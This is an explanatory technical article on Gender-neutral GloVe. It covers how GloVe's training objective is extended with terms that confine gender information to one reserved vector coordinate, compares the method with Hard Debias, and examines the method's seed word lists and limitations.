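# Gender-neutral GloVe: confining gender to one part of a word vector during training, and why the method cannot be applied to existing vectors

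## Word vectors, GloVe and the gender direction

Gender-neutral GloVe (GN-GloVe) trains word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language-processing programs. It gathers information about gender into one reserved coordinate of each vector, which a user can then keep or drop. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues described the method in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018). They built it by adding two terms to the training objective of GloVe, a widely used method from 2014. They were responding to work from 2016 that showed that vectors learned from ordinary text reproduce gender stereotypes and offered a first way to remove them.

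A word vector, or word embedding, usually has between 100 and 500 numbers, which a program computes from a large body of text (a corpus). Words that turn up in similar contexts get similar lists, so "doctor" lands near "physician" and a long way from "gravel". The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u·v is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Many authors first rescale every vector to length 1, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product.

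These vectors are static, meaning that each word has the same vector in every sentence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "bank", which has one vector for both the place that holds money and the side of a river. Models such as BERT and GPT instead compute a new vector from the surrounding words. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, still find static vectors valuable for low-resource settings, computationally efficient models and interpretability research. *StaRSE* (2026) adds cases limited by processor latency, memory, indexing overhead or hardware.

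### How GloVe turns counts into vectors

*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) starts from a table of counts, the co-occurrence matrix X. Its entry X_ij records how often word j appears within ten words of word i, on either side, in the corpus. A word d places away adds 1/d to the count, so closer neighbours weigh more. Dividing X_ij by its row total, X_i, gives P(j | i), the probability that a word found near i is j.

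Single probabilities are not very informative, because common words are near everything. Ratios are better. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. For "water", which goes with both, the ratio was 1.36, and for "fashion", which goes with neither, 0.96. Pennington and colleagues wanted such ratios to show up as differences between vectors. Since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, they could get this by asking that the dot product of two words' vectors equal the logarithm of the probability:

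w_i·w̃_j = log P(j | i) = log X_ij − log X_i

GloVe gives each word two vectors, w for when it is at the centre of the window and w̃ (the context vector) for when it is one of the neighbours. The term log X_i depends only on word i, so a single adjustable number b_i can replace it, and a matching number b̃_j for the context word restores the symmetry between the two roles. These numbers are called bias terms, but they have nothing to do with prejudice.

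A few hundred coordinates cannot satisfy that equation for every pair in a vocabulary of 400,000 words. GloVe therefore minimises the weighted sum of the squared errors, which Zhao and colleagues write as J_G:

J_G = Σ f(X_ij) (w_i·w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j − log X_ij)²

The sum runs over all pairs of words. The weighting function f(x) is (x/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 for counts of 100 or more. This gives rare, noisy pairs little weight and keeps very frequent pairs from dominating. Because f(0) = 0, the program avoids taking the logarithm of zero and can skip the empty cells, which make up 75 to 95% of the matrix. Pennington and colleagues chose the exponent 3/4 because it worked somewhat better than 1, and they offer no theory for it.

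As an example with invented values, let w_i = (1.2, 0.8) and w̃_j = (1.0, 1.5), so that their dot product is 2.4, and let the bias terms be 0.5 and 0.7. The model's value for the pair is the sum of these, 3.6. If the two words occurred together 50 times, the target is log 50 ≈ 3.91, so the error is about −0.31 and its square is 0.097. The weight f(50) is about 0.59, so the pair adds roughly 0.058 to J_G. The same error on a pair that occurred together only once would have a weight of 0.03 and add about a nineteenth as much. Training makes small adjustments to all the vectors and bias terms over many passes to lower J_G. At the end, the program adds each word's two vectors together, and users download the sum.

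### How a stereotype becomes geometry

Nothing in J_G mentions gender. Gender gets in through X, and the same algebra that handled "ice" and "steam" shows how. Put "he" and "she" in their place, and for any context word k

(w_he − w_she)·w̃_k ≈ log [ P(k | he) / P(k | she) ]

Suppose "programmer" makes up four times as large a share of the words around "he" as of those around "she". The right-hand side is then log 4, about 1.39, and J_G is lower when the vector for "programmer" points towards the "he" end of the line between the two pronouns. With equal shares, the right-hand side is log 1 = 0, and the vector is at right angles to that line. This is only approximate, because training also adjusts the bias terms and the same coordinates must fit every other pair of words. But it gives neutrality a geometric meaning, which all the methods below rely on.

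A word's position cannot be read from a single cell of the co-occurrence matrix. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers tend not to state the gender readers expect. Judged by those counts alone, "nurse" would be closer to the male words. Its vector is nevertheless closer to the female words, probably because its position depends on all the contexts it appears in, including the many it shares with other words.

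Bias in GloVe vectors can be traced directly to the training corpus. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) estimated how much each document contributed to a standard measure of bias. Because the co-occurrence matrix X is a sum of one matrix per document, they could subtract a document's counts and approximate how the vectors would shift. Their predictions of the effect of removing documents were very accurate on Wikipedia and *New York Times* text.

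The best-known evidence for stereotyped vectors is weak. Bolukbasi and colleagues took their title from an analogy in which subtracting "man" from the vector for "computer programmer" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "homemaker". Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, noticed that the usual code cannot return any of the words in the question, so "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" was an impossible answer. When they removed this restriction, the standard formula returned "doctor" for the doctor analogy and "computer programmer" for the programmer analogy. They accept that the vectors carry human biases but doubt that analogies are the way to show it.

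Projections do not have this defect. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured where occupation words lie along the line from "he" to "she" in vectors trained on Google News with another method, word2vec. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher" were at the "he" end. The positions correlated with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is (Spearman's ρ = 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank). They correlated more strongly, at 0.81, with the positions of the same occupations in GloVe vectors trained on web pages, so the pattern is not specific to one corpus or algorithm.

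### The gender direction and the classes of words

The difference between the vectors of a single pair of words, such as "she" and "he", is an unreliable measure of gender, partly because words can have several senses. "Man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and "grandfather" is also a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore computed the difference vectors of ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". These differences are not parallel, because the words in a pair differ in more than gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, and found one direction that accounts for most of the variation. This is the gender direction, g, a vector of length 1. The gender component of a word with vector w is the number w·g.

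The absolute cosine with g averaged 0.08 over 327 occupation words, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call substantial. A random direction in 300 dimensions would give about 0.046, so the average alone is not overwhelming evidence. Stronger evidence comes from which words lie at the two extremes.

The gender direction also partly reflects word frequency. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) doubled the sentences containing "boy" in a corpus, which made the word more frequent without changing its contexts, and then retrained GloVe. The difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman", and its angle to the difference vectors of the other word pairs also changed.

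Some words should have a component along g. The meanings of "mother" and "waiter" include a gender, so they are gender-definition words (Bolukbasi and colleagues say "gender specific"). All other words, including "doctor" and "nurse", are gender-neutral. A stereotyped word is a gender-neutral word whose vector still leans toward one gender. Deciding which words are gender-neutral takes some judgement. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted "vest" as neutral, reasoning that people of every gender wear every type of clothing, although the dictionary they used defines it as a men's undergarment.

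### Hard Debias

The 2016 paper also introduced Hard Debias, the method GN-GloVe competes with. Hard Debias is a post-processing method, which means it changes finished vectors and needs no corpus. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019) describes a cruder method from 2015, in which Ben Schmidt removed the gender component from the whole vocabulary. This moved "he" from the 1,826th closest word to "she" to the 6th closest. Hard Debias avoids this by treating gender-neutral words and gendered pairs differently.

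The method first finds g from the ten pairs. Because gender-definition words are far fewer than neutral words, it then identifies the gender-definition words and treats the rest as neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues selected 218 gender-definition words by hand from a vocabulary of 26,377, using dictionary definitions as a guide. They then trained a linear classifier on the vectors to recognize such words and applied it to the rest of the three-million-word Google News vocabulary, which brought the list to 6,449.

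Every word outside the list then loses its gender component, and the program rescales what is left to length 1:

w → (w − (w·g) g) / ‖w − (w·g) g‖

In two dimensions, with g = (1, 0), a vector (0.6, 0.8) for "nurse" would become (0, 0.8) and, after rescaling, (0, 1).

The last step equalises chosen pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Let ν be the average of the two vectors with its own gender component taken out. The pair becomes

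ν + s g and ν − s g, where s = √(1 − ‖ν‖²)

so that the two words differ in gender and in nothing else. A neutralised word w has w·g = 0, and its dot product with either member of the pair is therefore w·ν. "Babysit" ends up exactly as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother". The price is that any honest difference between the two words goes too, including the one that makes people grandfather a regulation and never grandmother it.

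This worked by the measures used in 2016. A majority of ten crowd workers judged 19% of the 150 top-ranked "she"–"he" analogies to be stereotyped before the treatment, and 6% after it. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

Zhao and colleagues, including Kai-Wei Chang, who had also worked on Hard Debias, found two faults in that method. One is that it works in stages, so the classifier's mistakes carry through to the vectors. If the classifier misses a gender-definition word, the projection removes part of the word's meaning, and if it wrongly flags a neutral word, the stereotype stays. The published figures suggest that this is a real worry. In cross-validation the classifier's F-score was 0.627, where 1 is perfect. The F-score combines the share of flagged words that are on the hand-made list of gender-definition words with the share of the list that the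 classifier flags. Its accuracy was above 99%, but a classifier that flagged nothing would also have exceeded 99%, because fewer than one word in a hundred was on the list.

Their other objection is that Hard Debias permanently removes gender information that some fields need. They mention medicine and social science, and cite a study of gender and prescription opioids and one of race and gender bias in the punishment of schoolchildren. The loss is perhaps less final than it sounds, since anyone who has kept the original vectors can go back to them. But someone who has only the treated vectors can't choose whether to use the gender information. GN-GloVe, which adds two loss terms during training, is meant to leave that choice to the user.

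## How the training objective separates gender from the rest of the vector

GN-GloVe keeps the GloVe loss J_G and adds two terms to it. Zhao and colleagues write the whole objective, which training makes as small as possible, as

J = J_G + λ_d J_D + λ_e J_E

J_D pushes male and female seed words, such as "waiter" and "waitress", apart in the coordinate reserved for gender. J_E pushes the other coordinates of gender-neutral words towards a right angle with the gender direction. The multipliers λ_d and λ_e set the weight of J_D and J_E relative to fitting the co-occurrence counts.

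### The reserved coordinate

Each word vector of d numbers has two parts, w = [w(a); w(g)]. The gendered sub-vector w(g) has k numbers, and the neutralised sub-vector w(a) has the remaining d − k. Zhao and colleagues set k = 1, so in a vector of 300 numbers, w(a) is the first 299 and w(g) is the last.

Splitting the vector has no effect by itself. J_G depends on the vectors only through their dot products, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together. So in ordinary GloVe, a direction such as gender can lie at any angle to the axes and is usually spread across all the coordinates. The two new terms tie gender to the last coordinate by treating it differently from the rest.

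J_G still applies to the whole vector, because the dot product is a sum over both parts:

w_i·w̃_j = w_i(a)·w̃_j(a) + w_i(g) w̃_j(g)

Because of this sum, gender information can move from one part of the vector to the other without worsening the fit. In the earlier example, the dot products of "he" and "she" with the context vector of "programmer" had to differ by log 4, or about 1.39. If w(g) is 1 for "he" and −1 for "she", a value of about 0.69 in the last coordinate of that context vector produces the whole difference. The other 299 coordinates no longer need to contribute to it, so J_E can remove their gender component without increasing J_G.

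The reserved coordinate therefore captures gender stereotypes as well as gender that is part of a word's definition, as Zhao and colleagues intended. In their plot of w(g), "waiter" and "waitress" lie far apart, and "doctor" and "housekeeper" also lean to different sides.

Zhao and colleagues confine every coordinate to the range from −1 to 1, so "he" and "she" can differ by at most 2 in w(g). Multiplying that difference by a context word's last coordinate also gives at most 2, so w(g) can account for a co-occurrence ratio of at most e², about 7.4. If a word is twenty times as common around one pronoun as around the other, some of the difference has to come from w(a).

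### How J_D drives the seed words apart

Zhao and colleagues give two versions of J_D. They used the L1 form unless they stated otherwise. Write S_M for the sum of w(g) over all the male seed words and S_F for the sum over the female ones. With k = 1, the L1 form is

J_D = −|S_M − S_F|

The minus sign turns a wide gap into a low loss, so minimising J widens the gap.

The gradient of a loss is the rate at which the loss rises as each number increases, and training moves each number in the opposite direction. If S_M is the larger sum, the gradient of J_D is −1 for the w(g) of every male seed word and +1 for the w(g) of every female seed word. With λ_d = 0.8 and a step size of 0.1, a male word's w(g) of 0.3 rises to 0.38, then to 0.46, and continues to rise by 0.08 per step, whatever its current value.

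J_G does not limit this push. Multiplying w(g) by ten for every word and dividing the last coordinate of every context vector by ten leaves all the products w_i(g) w̃_j(g) the same, so J_G does not change. J_E does not change either, because it does not contain w(g). But the gap between S_M and S_F becomes ten times as wide, which lowers J. Repeating this step lowers J without bound, so J has no minimum. The limits of −1 and 1 give it one. Zhao and colleagues say only that they imposed the limits to avoid numerical difficulty, but with the L1 form the problem has no solution without some such restriction.

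The L1 form also does not determine whether male words get positive or negative values of w(g). Flipping the sign of the last coordinate in all the vectors leaves J unchanged, and the L1 term only enlarges whatever difference the random starting values contain. Anyone using w(g) as a measure of gender should first check its sign for "he".

Another weakness is that J_D depends only on the totals for the male and female seed words. Two male words at 1 and 0 contribute as much as two at 0.5. If the co-occurrence counts keep one seed word near the middle, J_D does not push it any harder.

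The L2 form gives each word its own target:

J_D = Σ_male (1 − w(g))² + Σ_female (−1 − w(g))²

The targets could be any two values, and Zhao and colleagues chose 1 for male words and −1 for female words. The gradient for a male word is −2(1 − w(g)), so the push is proportional to the word's distance from its target. With the same multiplier and step size, each step closes 16% of that distance. A male word at 0.3 moves by 0.112, a word at 0.9 moves by 0.016, and a word at 1 does not move. The L2 push is stronger than the L1 push below 0.5 and weaker above it. Starting from 0.3, a word reaches the limit in nine steps under the L1 form, while under the L2 form it reaches about 0.85 in the same number of steps.

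The two versions are more alike than they look. Multiplying out the squares in the L2 form gives

J_D = −2(S_M − S_F) + Σ w(g)² + a constant

where the sum of w(g)² runs over all the seed words. The first part rewards the same gap as the L1 form, with the male end now fixed as the positive one. The second part is a charge on the size of each number, and it is this charge that creates the resting points at 1 and −1. In actual training a word may settle somewhat short of its target, because J_G acts on the same coordinate.

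Several later papers describe J_D incorrectly. *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2019) describes GN-GloVe as maximising the squared Euclidean (ℓ2) distance between the gendered sub-vectors. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues, 2020) and *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2021) give the same description. It fits neither form of J_D. The L1 form maximises a difference between two sums, without squaring it. The L2 form minimises squared distances, and it measures them from each word to a fixed target rather than between the two groups of words.

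Code written from these descriptions would train the vectors differently. The gradient of a squared gap is twice the gap, so the push on each word would grow as the two lists moved apart. With 200 words on each list, all at their limits, the gap would be 400 and the push on every word 800, compared with 1 under the L1 form. The limits would still stop the words at −1 and 1, but a multiplier of 0.8 would give a very different balance with J_G. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) and *Mitigating Gender Bias in Word Embeddings using Explicit Gender Free Corpus* (Hargrave) describe the loss correctly, though without formulas.

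### How J_E acts on neutral words

J_D settles where gender should go, and J_E is meant to clear it out of the other coordinates. For the gender-neutral words,

J_E = Σ_neutral (v_g·w(a))²

Here v_g is the gender direction within the 299 ordinary coordinates. It is the average difference over n predefined pairs of male and female words:

v_g = (1/n) Σ_pairs (w_male(a) − w_female(a))

The gender direction g in Hard Debias has length 1, but v_g need not, and its length affects how strongly J_E acts. The order of subtraction does not matter because J_E squares the dot product.

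A small example with invented numbers shows one step. Let w(a) have only two coordinates. If "he" minus "she" is (0.9, 0.5) and "waiter" minus "waitress" is (0.3, −0.1), the average is v_g = (0.6, 0.2). Let "nurse" have w(a) = (−0.5, 0.4). Then

v_g·w(a) = 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.4 = −0.22

so "nurse" leans towards the female end, and it adds 0.22² ≈ 0.048 to J_E. The gradient of this term with respect to w(a) is

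2(v_g·w(a)) v_g = 2 × (−0.22) × (0.6, 0.2) = (−0.264, −0.088)

With λ_e = 0.8 and a step size of 0.1, training subtracts 0.08 times the gradient, and "nurse" moves to about (−0.479, 0.407). Its new dot product with v_g is about −0.206.

The step is parallel to v_g, so it does not change the component of "nurse" perpendicular to v_g. Each further step multiplies the dot product by 1 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.8 × ‖v_g‖². The squared length of v_g is 0.4, so the factor is 0.936, and ten steps roughly halve the dot product. If v_g were half as long, each step would reduce the dot product by only 1.6% instead of 6.4%.

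Hard Debias would move "nurse" directly to (−0.17, 0.51), where the dot product is zero, and then rescale the vector. Repeated steps on J_E alone lead to (−0.17, 0.51) too, but during training J_G also affects the vector. Because J_E is a penalty and not a constraint, a neutral word can keep part of its gender component if this improves the fit enough.

How much it keeps depends on the strength of J_G. Write x for the dot product of "nurse" with v_g. Suppose that J_G is lowest at x = −0.22 and rises by c(x + 0.22)² as x moves away from there. Adding the penalty 0.8x² puts the minimum at

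x = −0.22 × c / (c + 0.8)

If c is 0.08, the lean almost disappears, shrinking to −0.02. If c is 0.8, half of it remains, and if c is 8, it hardly changes, ending at −0.2. A common word has many co-occurrence counts to fit, which tends to make c large. But c is small when the reserved coordinate can help fit those counts instead, as it did for "programmer". How well J_E works therefore depends partly on J_D, which spreads out the values of that coordinate.

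J_E pushes neutral words towards a right angle with the gender direction, v_g, where they lean neither male nor female. Sun and colleagues describe it as maximising the difference between the gender direction and the neutral dimensions. Taken literally, that would turn every neutral word towards the female end, because the vector of a given length that differs most from v_g points in the opposite direction.

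### Why v_g stays fixed during each pass

The pairs' vectors change throughout training, and v_g should change with them. Zhao and colleagues recompute it only at the start of each epoch (one full pass over the co-occurrence counts) and treat it as a constant until the next. They do this to save computation. If v_g could vary, J_E would also have a gradient for each word in the pairs. For "he" it would be

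(2/n) Σ_neutral (v_g·w(a)) w(a)

which is a sum over all the neutral words in the vocabulary. The vectors that Zhao and colleagues released cover 322,636 tokens, so computing that sum at every small step would be very slow.

Holding v_g constant saves time and also means that only the neutral words move in response to J_E. Turning the neutral words away from v_g makes v_g·w(a) small for all of them, but so does shrinking v_g itself by bringing the w(a) of "he" and "she", "waiter" and "waitress" and the other pairs closer together. With the full gradient, J_E would therefore put some pressure on the gendered words to lose their gender in w(a).

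The fixed direction is also slightly out of date for most of each epoch. This matters most at the beginning, because training starts from random vectors, so the first v_g is an average of random differences and has nothing to do with gender. This probably does little harm, since random differences largely cancel when averaged, which makes v_g short and the penalty weak. Under GloVe's defaults of 50 passes for vectors shorter than 300 numbers and 100 for longer ones, the program also re-estimates the direction many more times.

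### The published settings

Zhao and colleagues set both λ_d and λ_e to 0.8, and found in preliminary work on development data that the model was not sensitive to either. They trained the model on a 2017 copy of English Wikipedia and used the same text for the GloVe and Hard-GloVe vectors they compared it with, so differences between the three do not come from the corpus. They kept the defaults from the original GloVe paper for the other settings.

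Those defaults include an initial learning rate of 0.05 and a training procedure called AdaGrad. AdaGrad divides each step for a coordinate by the square root of the sum of that coordinate's past squared gradients. Suppose that the L1 push were the only force on a seed word's w(g). The gradient would then be 0.8 every time, and the t-th step would be

0.05 × 0.8 / √(t × 0.8²) = 0.05 / √t

The multiplier λ_d cancels out. In real training the cancellation is only partial, because J_G contributes to the same gradients, but it may help explain why the choice of λ_d made little difference. AdaGrad's steps get smaller, but their total still grows without limit, so the limits of −1 and 1 are still needed.

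As in ordinary GloVe, the published vector for a word is the sum of its centre vector w and its context vector w̃, so its coordinates can range from −2 to 2. Pennington and colleagues added the two vectors to reduce noise. With a symmetric window, the two sets of vectors play the same role and differ only because they start from different random values, so combining them should help. They found that it usually improved results slightly.

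That reasoning applies less clearly to GN-GloVe. As printed, J_D and J_E contain w but not w̃, and Zhao and colleagues do not say whether the context vectors receive the same treatment. If they do not, only J_G shapes the context vectors, which are added to the centre vectors to produce the published ones. The sum for "nurse" could then lean towards one gender even if its centre vector were at right angles to v_g.

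The released vectors are case-sensitive, so "Nurse" and "nurse" are separate entries. In January 2019 Zhao and colleagues added another set, trained on a different corpus, with 142,527 tokens.

### What the loss leaves free

The terms that act on a number depend on the kind of word and the part of the vector it belongs to:

| Words | Reserved coordinate, w(g) | Other coordinates, w(a) |
|---|---|---|
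| Male and female seed words | J_G and J_D | J_G |
| Gender-neutral words | J_G | J_G and J_E |

J_G is the only term that acts on the w(a) of "mother" and "father". It fits the contexts in which the words occur, and those contexts differ by gender. Zhao and colleagues describe the information in w(a) as independent of gender influence, but no term in the objective directly removes that influence from the w(a) of gendered words. At most, w(g) captures part of the difference between the contexts, so the other coordinates no longer have to encode that part.

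The method relies on gender remaining in w(a). It computes v_g as the average difference in w(a) between the words in gendered pairs. If those words did not differ on average, v_g would be zero and J_E would have no effect on any word. In the example above, "he" and "she" still differ by (0.9, 0.5) after a user drops w(g).

This is a fault only for some uses. It does no harm in a program that relies on the meaning of "mother". But Zhao and colleagues also mention résumé filters, and a developer might drop w(g) to try to make such a filter ignore gender. The vectors for "she" and "actress" in a résumé would still differ from those for "he" and "actor".

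GN-GloVe restricts neutral words less than its name suggests. J_E imposes one condition on 299 coordinates, which leaves 298 directions unrestricted. A neutral word can meet that condition exactly and still lean towards one member of a particular pair. For example, a word with w(a) = (−0.2, 0.6) has v_g·w(a) = 0, but its dot product is 0.12 with the difference between "he" and "she" and −0.12 with the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". The word leans male by the first pair and female by the second, and the two cancel in the average. Hard Debias prevents this for the pairs it equalises, but GN-GloVe has no equalising step.

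These leftover leanings can carry information about gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested individual female-male word pairs by checking whether words that crowd workers had suggested as female were closer to the pair's female word. The pairs predicted the gender of both stereotyped words and gender-definition words with roughly 80 to 90% accuracy.

In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, a study that covered GloVe, word2vec and FastText, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) applied principal component analysis to the differences between gendered word pairs to measure how much one direction captures. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for over 93%. These figures make it unlikely that one direction contains everything that distinguishes male words from female ones. They don't show that half of the gender information lies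 outside the main direction, because paired words differ in more than gender and a small sample of noisy differences spreads over several components in any case. The figures also may not apply exactly to GN-GloVe, which uses an average instead of a principal component and changes the vectors during training.

Kresin and colleagues also found that removing the first component brought the projection of neutral words on the gender direction close to zero. This is nearly true by definition, since the removed component is almost the same as the direction used for the measurement. The more informative finding is that removing any single component did not strongly change the results of a test of associations between groups of words.

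A low J_E guarantees little. If we rotated all the vectors of a finished GloVe model so that the average difference between male and female words pointed exactly along the last axis, the dot products would stay the same, and so would J_G. The average difference would then have no component in w(a), so v_g would be zero, and J_E would be zero for every word. But the vectors would still contain the same information. Dropping the last coordinate would remove one direction from the whole vocabulary, much as Ben Schmidt did in 2015, and leave every other trace of gender in place. GN-GloVe does not train this way, but such a solution would fully satisfy the J_E term of its objective.

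The objective also has no term that compares neutral words with each other. "Nurse" and "receptionist" can both be at right angles to v_g and still lie close together because they occur in similar contexts. Gonen and Goldberg's main criticism is that most pairs of words keep their earlier similarity, which lets gender be recovered from the neutral words.

*Learning Bias-reduced Word Embeddings Using Dictionary Definitions* (An, Liu and Zhang, 2022) describes DD-GloVe, a later modification of GloVe that changes several of these choices. Its penalty on gender covers every word in the vocabulary. The program averages the vectors of the words in a word's dictionary definition, and the average's component along the gender direction becomes the target for that word. The penalty is the distance between the target and the word's own component along that direction. The target for "nurse" is near zero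 because its definition contains no gendered word, while a word like "countrywoman" has a female target because its definition contains one. A word with no dictionary entry gets a target of exactly zero.

"Mother" and "father" would thus have a term outside J_G that regulates their gender component, which they lack in GN-GloVe. The quality of the target depends on the dictionary, and An and colleagues found no gendered word in the definitions of 52 of 379 gender-specific words. Their penalty, like J_E, measures gender along one direction, so they add a separate term that penalises any component of a word's vector at right angles to its definition. They also reweight the co-occurrence counts, so that a pair of words that lean towards the same gender counts for slightly less in the GloVe loss, and a pair that lean towards opposite genders counts for slightly more. GN-GloVe leaves J_G unchanged,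 so a stereotype in the counts affects w(a) at full strength throughout training, in every direction except the one that J_E penalises.

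## The word lists the method depends on

J_D and J_E are sums over particular words, so someone has to choose the words for each before training. Zhao and colleagues use the definitions in WordNet, a large database of English words and their meanings, to divide the whole vocabulary into male-definition, female-definition and gender-neutral words. J_D acts on the male and female words, and J_E acts on the neutral ones. They use another set of male-female pairs only to compute v_g, and do not say how many pairs it has.

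The two gendered lists are much shorter than the neutral one. Kaneko and Bollegala count 223 words on each gendered list, and Kumar and colleagues count 222. Zhao and colleagues define the neutral words as the remainder, which makes more than 99.8% of the vocabulary neutral. The released files probably don't include a neutral list, since Gonen and Goldberg separated GN-GloVe's gendered words from the rest using "the two lists" in the folder where Zhao and colleagues keep their seed words.

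### What is on the gendered lists

*Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) examines the word lists that researchers use to measure bias, and prints 33 words from each of GN-GloVe's two lists. Most of the words are unsurprising, and the lists are in matching order, so "countrywoman" is in the same position as "countryman", "niece" as "nephew" and "abbess" as "abbot".

Other entries are harder to defend. "Actor", "hosts" and "governors" are on the male list, apparently because "actress", "hostesses" and "governesses" are on the female one. But women can be governors, a host can be a computer or an animal with a parasite, and a governess is a woman who teaches children in a private household, not a female governor. "Dowry" and "brideprice" are payments. "Sororal", "divo" and "andropause" are too rare to affect training much. The female list also misspells "goddesses" as "godesses", so it covers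 the word only if the correct spelling is listed separately.

A pair like "governors" and "governesses" also affects the vectors of other words. J_D drives the pair apart in w(g), and training must also fit the pair's co-occurrence counts in J_G with those values. Words that occur near "governors" but rarely near "governesses", such as "election", will tend to get context vectors that lean male in the last coordinate. The coordinate reserved for gender therefore picks up some of the difference between politics and teaching. One such pair among more than two hundred has little influence, but many pairs skewed in the same way would matter, because averaging does not remove an error they share.

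The lists also need to contain the right form of each word. GN-GloVe's vectors are case-sensitive, and all the entries that Antoniak and Mimno print are in lower case. If the program looks for exact matches, "Mother" at the start of a sentence counts as neutral, and J_E pushes the gender component of its w(a) toward zero. Plurals need their own entries too. The lists include "widow" and "widows", and "countrywoman" and "countrywomen", but any missing form counts as neutral.

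### Whether the method finds neutral words by itself

All three classes of words enter GN-GloVe's objective as fixed sets, and no term can move a word from one set to another. The objective therefore does not support Zhao and colleagues' claim that GN-GloVe identifies gender-neutral words jointly with learning the vectors. They argue that the method needs no separate classifier as a result, and that the errors a classifier passes on to Hard Debias are "eliminated". Training does give every word a value of w(g), which could serve as a rough score of how gendered the word is, but that score does not affect which words J_E acts on.

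GN-GloVe uses a short list of gendered words instead of a trained classifier. The classifier in Hard Debias makes mistakes, but it also expands the hand-picked list. Zhao and colleagues don't expand theirs, so GN-GloVe treats every gendered word they left out as neutral.

Suppose first that a stereotyped word such as "nurse" ended up on the female list. J_E would no longer act on it, so its w(a) would keep whatever lean the corpus gave it. J_D would meanwhile push its w(g) towards the female end. With the L2 form, we can estimate the effect in the same way as for J_E above. Let J_G be lowest when the w(g) of "nurse" is −0.3, and let it rise by c(w(g) + 0.3)² away from that value. Adding the penalty 0.8(−1 − w(g))² puts the minimum at

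w(g) = −(0.3c + 0.8) / (c + 0.8)

For c = 0.8 this is −0.65, more than twice the lean that the counts alone would produce. Hard Debias does less damage here because it leaves a wrongly flagged word unchanged, whereas GN-GloVe strengthens the stereotype. Dropping w(g) removes only the part that J_D added.

Omitting a gendered word from the lists does less harm. If "stewardess" were on neither gendered list, J_E would reduce the gender component of its w(a), just as it does for "nurse". But J_G would still act on its w(g), which should end up on the female side because the word occurs in many of the same contexts as "waitress" and "actress". A user who keeps the whole vector may therefore lose little gender information, whereas Hard Debias would have removed the gender component altogether. Zhao and colleagues tested two pairs that were not among the seed words, and the next section gives the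 results.

GN-GloVe does not eliminate the errors that come from the word lists. Leaving a gendered word off the lists does less harm than it does in Hard Debias, but putting a neutral word on them does more.

Kaneko and Bollegala write that the method starts from a word list for each of the three classes and "does not debias words in these lists". This is true of the feminine and masculine words, because J_D increases the gender information in w(g) and nothing directly reduces it in w(a), but it is false of the neutral words, which are the only ones J_E acts on. Since the three lists make up the whole vocabulary, the claim would also mean that GN-GloVe does not debias any words.

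### First names and borderline words

First names are the largest group of words that a rule based on definitions handles awkwardly. "Mary" has no definition as "mother" does, but most readers take Mary to be a woman. Names also carry enough information about gender to replace pairs like "man" and "woman" when computing a gender direction. In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019), a direction computed from first names alone and one computed from such pairs identified much the same words as the most gendered.

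None of the 66 entries that Antoniak and Mimno print is a name. A name on neither gendered list counts as neutral in the objective, so J_E acts on it. This is desirable for a résumé filter, and Zhao and colleagues worry about filters that discriminate by gender "as reflected by their name". A program that works out whom "she" refers to needs names to keep their gender, because Mary is a more likely match than John. GN-GloVe could in principle serve both uses if the gender of a name moved out of w(a) and into w(g). In practice the separation is incomplete. Gonen and Goldberg found that women's names in GN-GloVe were still closer to words about family, and men's names to words about careers.

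Kumar and colleagues' own method, which changes existing vectors, instead exempts names from debiasing because names "hold important gender information". It also exempts words such as "beard" and "bikini". Kaneko and Bollegala also want such words to keep their gender information, which they consider useful for recommendation systems, for example.

Words like "beard" are hard to classify as gendered or neutral. "Beard" names something men have rather than a man, so it doesn't obviously belong with "father" and "uncle". But treating it as neutral means trying to remove a fact about the world rather than a stereotype. Following WordNet strictly doesn't settle such cases well either, because it would put "vest" on the male list based on its definition, and J_D would then push the word towards the male pole.

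The objective does not require the lists to cover the whole vocabulary. A simple remedy, which Zhao and colleagues did not use, would be to leave "beard", "vest" and "governors" off all the lists, so that J_G alone determines their vectors, as in ordinary GloVe.

### How much the choice of seed words matters

There is a good deal of evidence that results change with the seed words, though most of it concerns measuring bias. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) measured the gender lean of 320 occupations in vectors trained on Google News, repeating the measurement with ten different word pairs from the list of Bolukbasi and colleagues. By one measure, "surgeon" leaned male with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". With the two measures based on projection, only about a quarter of the occupations leaned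 the same way for all ten pairs.

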